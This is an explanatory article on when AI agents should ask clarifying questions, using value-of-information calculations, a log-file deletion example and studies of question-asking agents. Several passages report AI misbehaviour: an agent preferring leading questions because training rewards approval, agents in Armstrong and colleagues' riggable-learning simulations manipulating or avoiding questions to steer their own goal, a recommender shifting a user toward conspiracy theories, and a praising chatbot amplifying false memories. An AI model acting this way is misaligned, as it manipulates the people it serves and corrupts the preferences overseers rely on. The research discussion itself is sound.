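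In a two-week study with 37 people, the version that asked at random asked each person an average of 21 questions a day. The most selective version, which could also set aside old answers that no longer fit the situation, asked fewer than five, with about 36 per person in the first week and almost none in the second. It still predicted busyness correctly 70% of the time, compared with 66% for the random version. People also found it less annoying, although every version asked about two extra questions an hour to test its accuracy. Even so, 24 of the 36 people who answered a survey preferred to limit the questions to a short training period.

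Users can also specify the cost of an interruption in advance. The users of *Bayesphone* (2005), a system for handling phone calls, entered the amounts they would pay to avoid a ringing phone when the cost of interruption was high, medium or low, and marked which level applied to each meeting. Setup takes some time, but the answers can be used for many later decisions. If a better estimate of the query cost saves six seconds per task, users recover ten minutes of setup time after 100 tasks.

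For many decisions, a rough default for how long a question takes is enough. When there is no backup and the agent is 95% sure, it should ask, whether the question takes one minute or nine. When the files are easy to restore, it should act, whether a question would take one minute or 20. A more accurate estimate has value only if it could change the choice.

Permission settings work badly when they are too broad. By June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had created rules that let some shell commands run without asking permission. Most of these users had allowed any command that starts a general-purpose programming language, which permits almost anything. Users who only wanted fewer requests for harmless commands had therefore also removed the requests for dangerous ones. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on, so the classifier still checks those commands.

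## What if the answer is unreliable or shaped by the question?

A question that is quick to answer may still not be worth asking, because the answer may be wrong. The principal may misread the question, guess, or form an opinion only because the agent asked for one. Howard's rule can account for ordinary mistakes if the agent knows how common they are. It works less well when the wording of the question influences the answer.

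### How accurate an answer has to be

Suppose again that nobody has backed up the log files. Wrongly deleting by age loses 200 minutes, and wrongly deleting only the old server's logs loses 10. The agent is 99% sure that the principal meant age, so deleting by age has an expected loss of two minutes. A perfect answer is therefore worth two minutes, and a question takes only one, so the agent should ask.

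Now suppose the principal's answer is right only 90% of the time, whichever reading they meant.

| Principal meant | Principal says | Probability | Agent deletes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | "By age" | 0.891 | By age | 0 |
| Age | "The old server" | 0.099 | Only the old server's logs | 10 |
| The old server | "By age" | 0.001 | By age | 200 |
| The old server | "The old server" | 0.009 | Only the old server's logs | 0 |

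If the answer is "the old server", the agent is still about 92% sure that the principal meant age. But deleting by age has an expected loss of 16.7 minutes, compared with 9.2 for deleting only the server's logs, so the agent follows the answer even though it is probably a mistake. Over all four rows, the expected loss is 0.99 + 0.2 = 1.19 minutes. Asking reduces the expected loss by 0.81 minutes but takes one minute, so the agent should act without asking.

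The same steps work for any accuracy r. The answer matters only when the principal says "the old server". If that is true, it prevents a loss of 200 minutes, and if it is false, it wastes 10:

Value of the answer = 0.01 × r × 200 − 0.99 × (1 − r) × 10 = 11.9r − 9.9

The answer's value falls to zero when r, the probability that it is right, drops to about 83%. Below that, the agent does better to delete by age regardless of what the principal says, so the answer changes nothing. The answer must be right about 92% of the time to be worth a minute.

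If answers are always correct, the agent should ask when its confidence in the age reading is between 10% and 99.5%. If they are 90% accurate, the range shrinks to about 72% to 98.9%. Even a poor answer can help in the middle of that range. At 95% confidence, an answer that is right only 60% of the time is worth 1.7 minutes.

An agent that trusts every answer can do worse than one that never asks. If the principal is right 80% of the time and the agent always obeys, it loses an average of 2.4 minutes, before counting the question, compared with two minutes if it never asks. Similarly, in the off-switch game, the principal's errors could make it better for the agent not to defer.

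### When the principal doesn't know

Suppose 80% of principals know the answer and the rest pick one at random. The agent then gets the right answer 90% of the time, so the question is worth 0.81 minutes. If the agent adds "I don't know" as an option and those who don't know choose it, the question is worth 1.6 minutes, and the agent should ask. An "I don't know" gives the agent no information but doesn't mislead it, which may be why REVOIR still worked with a simulated user who often couldn't remember.

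An agent can also avoid questions the principal probably can't answer. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, ICML 2026) studied which questions are worth asking about software bugs. It used 500 real bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether an agent's repair works. GPT-5 rewrote each report in three ways, leaving out one or more of six kinds of information, such as error messages or software versions.

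On a sample of 700 rewritten reports, missing information cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. To find out which kinds of information mattered most, the researchers trained a model to predict success from the information present. They calculated *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging what each input adds to different combinations of the others. Error information had the highest value, at 0.183, followed by details of how to make the repair, at 0.098, and a description of the correct behaviour, at 0.057. The confidence intervals overlapped, so this ranking is tentative.

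A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the requested information and the rewritten report lacked it. Answerable questions, such as "Which Python version?", tended to be about things a user could see or copy. A question such as "What is the middleware execution order?" is about the program's internal workings, which most users don't know. When models asked more questions, the answerable share fell and the success rate levelled off.

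Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, to ask questions before the coding agent starts work. Its reward had four equal parts, which favoured questions that the report didn't already answer, that differed from one another and from stock questions, that the user could answer, and that asked for the most useful kinds of information. The table shows results on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 simulating the user.

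| Who asks the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, trained without the usefulness reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, but it asked 41% fewer questions. If a repair saves the principal an hour and each question takes two minutes, CLARITI's questions save a net 2.6 minutes per report, while GPT-5's lose 2.3. In one case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none.

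The fifth row is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. The version in that row still did slightly better than asking nothing, and GPT-5 Nano fixed more bugs with the same share of answerable questions, about 34%. Even CLARITI's share was only 37%. The simulated user took its answers from the full report, whereas a real user might guess. That report is also an imperfect guide to what a real user knows.

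### Preferences formed while answering

So far, each wrong answer has misreported something definite, which is what the principal meant. Sometimes there is nothing definite to report. Psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in a series of experiments on gambling, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes one pair of bets, in which each chip was worth 25 cents:

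- **Likely win:** an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- **Large win:** a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets gain nine chips on average. When people chose between them, about half picked each. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the bet with the large win. Of those who had chosen the bet with the likely win, 87% put a higher price on the other one. The usual explanation is that when people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, but when they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning.

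The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

Two reasonable ways of asking can produce opposite preferences, and neither answer is clearly the true one. Howard's formula assumes that the principal already has one of the possible goals and that the answer is evidence about which. This is a fair assumption about what a principal meant by "old log files" an hour ago, but it is doubtful for a trade-off they have never considered, such as how much disk space to give up to make faults easier to trace. The agent might delete different files depending on whether it asks "Would you rather keep these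 logs or free the space?" or "How much would you pay to keep these logs?"

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar instability in ratings of the kind developers use to train language models. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart.

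Most of these ratings were fairly stable, and principals probably care more about their own files than paid raters do about a stranger's chat. But even a little instability can matter. If one principal in six would change their answer about the log files depending on the wording, answers would be right at most 92% of the time on average across the two wordings, which is barely enough to justify the one-minute question.

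### Leading questions

A question can also change what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The table shows how often people later had false memories of the five misleading details.

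| Who asked the questions | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| A written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| A chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| A chatbot that praised and elaborated on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions alone doubled the rate of false memories, and a chatbot that agreed with every answer raised it further. The researchers had told that chatbot to reinforce people's answers, so the result shows that an agent can have this effect, but not that a typical one does. A principal also relies on memory to say what they meant an hour ago, so an agent that asks "You meant everything over thirty days old, right?" may lead them to remember meaning that.

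Suppose every principal says "yes" when the agent asks a leading question about its plan to delete by age. The agent learns nothing from the reply and deletes by age as it would have done anyway, so the question is worth nothing. But an agent that treats "yes" as proof of the goal will think its expected loss has fallen from two minutes to zero, and will value the question as highly as a perfect answer. If its training rewards approval, the agent may also have a reason to prefer the leading question. When it is 99% sure of its plan, a neutral question would get approval only 99% of the time, while the leading question always gets it. If the agent were only 60% sure, this reason would be much stronger.

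### When asking changes the goal

The proof that free information does no harm requires the posteriors to average to the prior. Leading questions break this condition. In the example, the agent expects to move from 99% to 100% every time. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with.

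Their example is a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues simulated this with an agent that loses 0.1 for every step it takes, and found two ways in which its decisions about asking went wrong:

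- **It asked a pointless question.** The agent already knew that the mother would say "banker", but it walked over to hear her say it, because only her answer would make banking its official goal. It earned 9.5, when going straight to the money would have earned 9.9.
- **It refused to ask.** When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Its official goal stayed half banker and half doctor, so it took the money and credited itself with 4.9. Judged by the goal both parents would have given it, it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

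A developer can't rule out manipulation by checking only that the posteriors average to the prior. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. Its chance of being rewarded for a white win is still 50%, but losing is much easier than winning. Howard's formula needs the stronger condition that the goal depends only on facts the agent can't change, which Armstrong and colleagues call *uninfluenceable* learning.

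If a question can change the goal, someone also has to decide whether the old or the new preference counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but seeing the theories makes him believe them, and he then rates it at +100. A system that maximises his total rating over more than two steps will always show them. Judging the system only by Bob's initial preferences would avoid this, but if Bob already believed the theories, the system would keep him that way. The paper compares eight definitions of what the system should aim for and finds that each one either rewards unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

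A clarifying question can change what the principal prefers, so its estimated value depends on whether the earlier or later preference counts. Counting only the earlier one gives the agent no credit for showing the principal a fact that rightly changes their mind, but counting only the later one gives it full credit for talking them into something.

### When the principal and the agent want different things

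A principal can also shape an answer deliberately, to influence what the agent does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed what economists call *cheap talk*, messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't check. In its model, the sender knows a fact and the receiver chooses an action, but the two prefer somewhat different actions.

Suppose an agent manages a company's log storage and asks a department how long to keep its logs. The best period for the company is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 days, and only the department knows it. Since the department doesn't pay for storage, it wants its logs kept 12 days longer than is best for the company. If the agent believed the department's answer, the department would add 12 days. The agent would expect this and subtract 12 days, so the department would add more.

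The most informative answer that both sides can rely on is whether the best period is less or more than 26 days. The agent then keeps the logs for the average of the range the department chose, which is 13 or 63 days. If the best period is exactly 26 days, the department would like 38, which is halfway between 13 and 63, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. It prefers the lower range when the best period is under 26 days and the higher range when it is over, so it answers honestly.

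In general, if b is the difference between the two sides' preferred actions as a fraction of the whole range, each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. The largest possible number of intervals, N, is the largest whole number for which

2bN(N − 1) < 1

The table applies this to the storage example. The last column assumes that the loss grows with the square of the error, as in the standard version of the model.

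| Extra days the department wants | Ranges it can report | Value of the answer compared with a perfect one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact number | 100% |
| 1 | 7 | 96% |
| 4 | 4 | 84% |
| 8 | 3 | 68% |
| 12 | 2 | 58% |
| 25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0% |

Asking for more detail doesn't help when interests conflict. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a wider communication channel can't produce finer messages in that case, because the sender has no reason to send them.

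This limit matters when the agent also serves someone other than the principal. For example, a customer may understate their budget to a shop's agent, or an employee may tell an agent that divides computing time among several teams that a job is more urgent than it is. The limit doesn't apply when the principal and the agent want the same thing, because the principal then gains nothing by misleading the agent.

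A small conflict may also do no harm if there are only a few possibilities. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example in which the fact can take only four evenly spaced values. Complete honesty is possible there if the conflict is small enough, because even the smallest lie would move the action too far. Likewise, a principal has no reason to lie about which log files they meant unless they would prefer the wrong deletion.

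The theory assumes that both sides reason strategically, but in laboratory experiments people often reveal more than it predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role and found that they revealed far more. The models typically reported the true number plus their own bias, which a receiver could subtract. When told how many intervals the theory predicts, the reasoning models often reported the correct intervals. These models could send strategic messages but didn't do so unprompted, which matters when one agent answers another's questions.

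### How to get better answers

The simplest remedy is to word the question neutrally. For example, the agent can ask, "Did you mean every log over thirty days old, only the old server's logs, or something else?" This doesn't presuppose an answer, and the agent can also offer "I don't know" as an option. A developer can randomly vary the wording and the order of the options, then compare the answers to measure how much these choices affect them.

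The developer can also fix the wording in advance, so that the agent can't steer the answer by choosing how to ask. Armstrong and colleagues propose a more general form of this, in which the agent's goal is whatever the principal would have said under a fixed default policy. In their simulations, the goal was always what the mother would say, so the agent had nothing to gain by asking the father instead, and it didn't ask at all when her answer was already known. This approach requires the developer to specify the default precisely, and makes it harder for people to change the goal later.

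Neutral wording helps less when the principal has no settled preference. The agent can then show the consequences of each option, such as a list of the files it would delete. If reading the list takes an extra half-minute but raises the accuracy of the answer from 90% to 99%, the value of the answer rises from 0.81 to 1.88 minutes. Net of the time taken, asking then gains 0.38 minutes instead of losing 0.19. However, a long list can contribute to approval fatigue, and an agent that chooses which consequences to show can still steer the answer.

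Showing someone the consequences of a choice may shape their preference as well as reveal it. Slovic quotes the view that designers of surveys about complex values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". He also describes a philosopher's warning that doctors who help patients form a preference must avoid dominating them. An agent that helps a principal think through an unfamiliar choice is in a similar position.

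The agent can also compare answers with behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and it predicts what people do. If a principal says "delete by age" but restored some of the old server's logs last week, the agent has reason to check. These tests can't detect a principal who consistently uses a word in a different sense from the agent, such as someone who always uses "old" to mean "from before the spring".

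Checking is most useful after a surprising answer. In the 90% example, 11 out of 12 "old server" replies are mistakes. A second answer is then worth 6.6 minutes if it is equally reliable and its errors are independent of the first answer's errors. The option to check also makes the first question worth asking. A principal who misunderstood the first question may misunderstand the second in the same way, so the agent should ask in different words or show the files.

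Practice can also make preferences more consistent. Slovic reports that economists tried repeatedly to eliminate the reversals between choices and prices. They finally succeeded in experimental markets, where people made similar decisions many times, saw the results and lost money for being inconsistent. A principal who has seen the results of several log deletions may therefore give more reliable answers than one considering the question for the first time.

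## When during a task should the agent ask, and how many questions?

Howard's rule compares asking one question with acting now, but on a long task an agent can ask several questions at different times. If it estimates the value of each question separately, it may ask none of them, even when asking them all would be worthwhile.

### Two answers that help only together

Suppose an agent has to copy log files from one machine to another. Each machine has compression either on or off, and the agent can't see the settings. A plain copy works if the settings match, but the agent has to convert the files first if they differ. The right method saves ten minutes and the wrong one saves nothing. Each setting is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the other, and asking about one takes a minute.

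Without asking, the agent has an even chance of picking the right method, so it expects to save five minutes. If it learns only that the first machine has compression on, the second still has an even chance of matching, so that answer is worth nothing by itself. The same is true of an answer about the second machine alone. Both answers together raise the expected saving to ten minutes. The pair is therefore worth five minutes and takes two, for a net gain of three.

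An agent that follows the one-step rule misses this gain. It guesses because each question, evaluated alone, is worth zero and takes a minute. If it already knew the first setting, it would ask about the second, because that answer would then be worth five minutes.

*Sequential valuation* fixes this by counting the questions that could follow. Let V(p) be the expected utility of acting now, as before, and W(p) the expected utility when the agent may keep asking:

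W(p) = the larger of V(p) and the maximum, over questions, of Σ P(x) W(pₓ) − c

The one-step rule uses V(pₓ) where the equation uses W(pₓ). The agent solves the equation backwards. Once it knows one setting, acting is worth 5 and asking about the other is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Before it knows either, asking is therefore worth 9 − 1 = 8 and acting is worth 5, so it asks.

### Why agents rarely plan ahead in full

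The difficulty is the number of cases. Each yes-or-no question is unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no", so ten questions give 59,049 possible states of knowledge and twenty give about 3.5 billion. That is too many states for an agent that uses a language model to estimate the probabilities in each one.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that choosing the best set of observations is intractable even when the unknowns form a fairly simple network. They found efficient exact methods for unknowns linked in a chain, such as successive temperature readings from one sensor. Choosing observations one at a time has no general performance guarantee. For expected information gain, however, the algorithms in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) are guaranteed, under an independence assumption, to find a set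 with about 63% of the largest possible gain. This guarantee does not extend to the value of a decision.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, proposed a compromise for medical diagnosis:

1. Value each question by itself. If any is worth more than its cost, ask the one with the highest net value.
2. Otherwise, rank the questions by net value, then value the first two together, the first three together, and so on.
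3. If any of these groups is worth more than it costs, ask the first question, then repeat the calculation with the answer.

With the two settings, the group of two has a net value of three minutes, so the agent asks. The method can still miss a useful pair. If four irrelevant questions ranked ahead of the two settings, the first group to contain both would take six minutes and be worth only five, so the agent would not ask.

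Calculating the value of a large group of questions is also slow, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers. Heckerman and his co-authors found a shortcut for problems with two hypotheses and two actions. Each answer has a *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. If the answers are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, their weights add up, and the total for many answers roughly follows a bell curve. The value of the group then depends on how much of the curve lies beyond the point where the agent would change its action.

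The shortcut fails on the two settings. "Compression is on" is equally likely whether or not the settings match, so its weight is zero. The other setting's weight is also zero, so the total is zero. The independence assumption is wrong here because if the settings match, one determines the other. Heckerman and colleagues suggest merging dependent pieces of evidence, which here means treating the two settings as one question with four possible answers.

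### When a little information is worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that the first small amount of information can have zero marginal value. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions. The original theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible states and answers, and that the probabilities of the answers change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. It also assumes that some best policy changes continuously at zero information and prescribes the same action there whatever the answer.

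If information is worth anything under these conditions, its marginal value must rise over some range. Someone who pays a fixed price per unit will then buy either a substantial amount or none.

In the log-file example, with the original figures and 90% confidence in the age reading, a colleague's answer is worth nothing unless the colleague is right more than 56.25% of the time. Above that, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.16 minutes to the answer's value, up to seven minutes for a colleague who is always right.

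The theorem does not strictly cover the two compression settings, because the two copying methods are equally good at the start. Chade and Schlee point out that when actions tie, even a slight change in belief can change the choice and so have value. For example, an answer from a colleague who was right 51% of the time about whether the settings match would be worth 0.1 minutes. Learning only one setting is still worth nothing, but that is because it does not change the probability of a match.

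Whitmeyer (2024) argues in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that the result depends on how one measures information. If the decision-maker can choose the most useful information of a given amount, even a little has positive marginal value. For example, a colleague who is right about the log files 56% of the time provides about 0.004 bits, which are worth nothing. A colleague who knows the answer once in 125 times, and otherwise admits to not knowing, provides about the same number of bits, but asking them is worth about three seconds because their answer is decisive when they have one.

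### How many questions help in practice

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores whole conversations instead of single questions. A model gets 1 point for identifying what the user meant, minus penalties for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions. The model's *regret* is the gap between its score and that of a planner with a fixed list of possible meanings and useful questions. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they asked and when they stopped.

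Some agents stop asking questions too early. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 software projects on real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. Nine models could ask a simulated client unlimited questions before writing any code. On average, they stopped when the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the initial request.

| Model | Projects passed without asking | After asking | With complete requirements |
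|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate was 26 percentage points lower because of the requirements it failed to obtain. On a $4,000 job that pays only for success, that is an expected loss of $1,040, which would justify many more questions if the model could have worked out what to ask.

Letting an agent ask more questions does not always help, however. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) let an agent ask up to three or up to ten questions about each of 189 programming tasks. It asked about 2.6 and 7 on average, then passed a clearer description to a model that wrote a formal specification. When GPT-5.6 wrote the specifications, the share that were correct rose by as much as 6.3 percentage points, to 65.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both asked the questions and wrote the specifications,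 the share fell under both limits. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote them, it fell with the limit of ten. The simulated developer had the reference solution, so the losses can't be explained by the developer not knowing the answers. The writing models may have mishandled the extra detail.

### Asking early or late

An agent that asks before doing any work may waste a question on something it would have found in the files. An agent that asks late may have to throw work away. Let f be the chance that it finds the answer by itself while working, and w the work it loses if it has to ask after all. Asking at once loses c, and working first has an expected loss of (1 − f)(c + w). Working first is therefore better when

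(1 − f)w < fc

If a question takes one minute and the agent has a 60% chance of finding the answer on its own, it should work first as long as it risks losing less than 1.5 minutes of work. Reading files puts almost no work at risk, so an agent should usually read them before asking.

Gulati and colleagues expected the loss from waiting to depend on what is missing. They put an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t:

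value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing detail. It should rise quickly for a missing goal, which shapes everything the agent does, and more steadily for a missing input, which affects only some steps.

To test this, they supplied the missing detail at five points during their 84 tasks. They set each point as a percentage of the average number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. The detail arrived as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

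The experiment used 36 tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas, 30 simulated office tasks from TheAgentCompany and 18 code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model attempted each task three times under each condition, for a total of 6,048 runs. The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and missing part | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
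|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| MCP-Atlas, context | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 19% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
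| TheAgentCompany, constraint | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 75% | 92% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 92% | 67% |

The value of an answer falls most steeply when the goal is missing on MCP-Atlas. If a success saves the principal an hour, an answer about the goal is worth 23 minutes when it comes 10% of the way through the task, six minutes at 30%, about two at halfway and nothing after that. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after one or two. In one task, the user wanted a file suitable for a spreadsheet, but without guidance three models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three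 had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

Answers about inputs lost their value more gradually on MCP-Atlas, probably because agents could find some inputs themselves. An agent that didn't know which table held the customer records could list the tables and look.

In the code repairs, an answer about the goal still raised the success rate from 46% to 71% when it came at the 90% point, a gain worth 15 minutes. This contradicts Gulati and colleagues' summary of their results, that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. An agent can usually revise code it has already written, which may be why late answers helped. On the office tasks, the agents succeeded so rarely that timing made no clear difference.

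Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since each row is based on 5 to 65 combinations of task and model. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found a significant benefit only for missing goals and constraints, only on tasks that fail without the detail, and only up to the 30% point.

They also counted how many of the actions taken before the message did not appear in runs with complete instructions. The share of such actions rose from zero at the 10% point to 22% at the 90% point on the office tasks, and from 38% to 53% on MCP-Atlas. On the code repairs, their number rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures overstate the waste, because some of the extra actions were useful exploration.

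When they could choose for themselves, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked about halfway through the task, which Gulati and colleagues consider too late for questions about the goal. But those sessions used the office tasks, where an answer about the goal did not help at any of the five points, so asking earlier might have changed little. GPT-5.2 asked in over twice as many sessions as Claude but succeeded in 3% of them, compared with 11% for Claude.

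The experiment measures what an agent loses by getting an answer late. It leaves out any benefit of investigating before asking, because the researchers always supplied exactly the right detail, whereas an agent at its first step may not know what is missing.

### Questions before the work or throughout it

Li and colleagues compared two ways of working on their freelance projects. The agent either asked all its questions before coding or could keep asking while it coded. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49% of projects when it had to ask first and 26% when it could ask throughout. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%.

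An ideal agent could not do worse if allowed to ask later, since it could still ask everything at the start. The drop therefore comes from mistakes by these agents, not from late answers being less valuable. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new requirements. In support of this, both models' descriptions of what the client wanted were also less accurate when they had asked throughout the task.

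Principals may not be able to answer everything at the start, either. In the real client conversations behind the projects, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came out in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), simulated users who changed their minds tended to reveal new information late, and those with vague requests revealed it gradually.

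### Four ways to ask

The best time to ask depends on five quantities. Interrupting the principal causes a loss i and answering one question causes a loss a, so the loss from a separate question is i + a. For a draft, r is the time the principal takes to review it, p is the chance that it is right, and k is the loss from correcting it if it is wrong.

| Policy | Expected loss | When it has the highest expected value |
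|---|---|---|
| Ask first | i + a | The answer shapes most of the work and the agent is unlikely to find it alone |
| Ask when blocked | (1 − f)(i + a + w) | The agent will probably find the answer, and a late question wastes little work |
| Collect n questions into one message | i + na + d, where d is the loss from holding them back | Interruptions are expensive, most of the answers will matter, and other work can continue |
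| Show a reversible draft | r + (1 − p)k | The principal can review and correct the draft quickly |

Suppose an agent has to write a report and doesn't know which of two kinds the principal wants. Working on the report won't reveal which, and writing the wrong kind wastes 20 minutes. Asking first takes three minutes, two for the interruption and one for the answer. Asking after writing the wrong kind brings the loss to 23 minutes. If the agent instead writes a draft without asking, and the draft takes a minute to review, the average loss is 11 minutes when the two kinds are equally likely. The draft would beat asking first only if the agent were more than 90% sure which kind the principal wants.

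If the agent instead needs to know which table holds the customer records, it might have an 80% chance of finding out on its own and lose only two minutes of work if it doesn't. The expected loss is then one minute if it waits until it is blocked to ask, and three minutes if it asks first.

Asking three questions in separate messages loses nine minutes, while asking them in one message loses five, so collecting the questions is better if holding them back loses less than four minutes. Collecting also helps with the two compression settings. Neither question is worth asking alone, but even under the one-step rule, an agent that evaluates both as a single message can see that the message is worth five minutes.

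The drawback is that the agent must choose every question before it gets any answers. With these figures, when the second question matters only after a particular reply to the first, including it saves time only if the chance of that reply is more than one in three. The instructions that Li and colleagues gave their agents allow related questions in one message but advise against opening with a general questionnaire about the whole project.

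Drafts suit tasks where mistakes are quick to correct. Suppose the agent is 90% sure which log files are old and moves them to a folder. Reviewing the list takes half a minute and correcting a mistake takes three minutes, so the expected loss is 0.8 minutes, compared with three minutes for asking a question. REVOIR likewise asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers.

A draft can also contain questions. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that an AI system choose the kind of rough draft that would best expose what is unclear, and add comments where the system is uncertain. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant chooses in each round between asking, showing a draft and finishing. Before showing a draft, it predicts the user's reply and revises the draft if it expects the user to be dissatisfied.

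Corrections take the principal's time too. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a very small study in which one participant corrected a chatbot five times when it answered at once. With a second system that asked first, the participant went through three rounds of questions, and so still had to explain, but did it at the start.

Some corrections also take more work than others. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes a user who pointed out an option the agent had overlooked, and another who reverted its finished work and demanded a completely different approach. A low k is realistic for the first kind of correction but not the second.

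The formula for drafts also assumes that the principal notices every mistake. Suppose the principal overlooks half of the wrong moves and loses an hour to each of those when the folder is later emptied. The expected loss then rises from 0.8 minutes to 3.65 minutes, and the agent should ask first.

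## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

When a mistake is irreversible, the loss A can be so large that applying the asking threshold, 1 − c/A, requires probabilities nobody can estimate. Suppose the log files are a company's only evidence in a lawsuit, and losing them would be as bad as wasting a million minutes, or about eight years of full-time work. If a question takes one minute, the agent should delete the files without asking only if it is more than 99.9999% sure that the principal wants them gone.

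### Chances of one in a million

A developer could rarely show that an agent is that reliable. To be 95% confident that it is wrong less than once in a million times, the developer would need about three million audit answers with no wrong guesses. At a minute each, that is 25 years of full-time work. A language model can easily output "99.9999%", but if the right figure is 99.99%, acting has an expected loss of 100 minutes instead of one. The agent must also allow for errors outside its calculation. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the true goal is missing from its list, its confidence in any listed goal should not exceed 99.99%.

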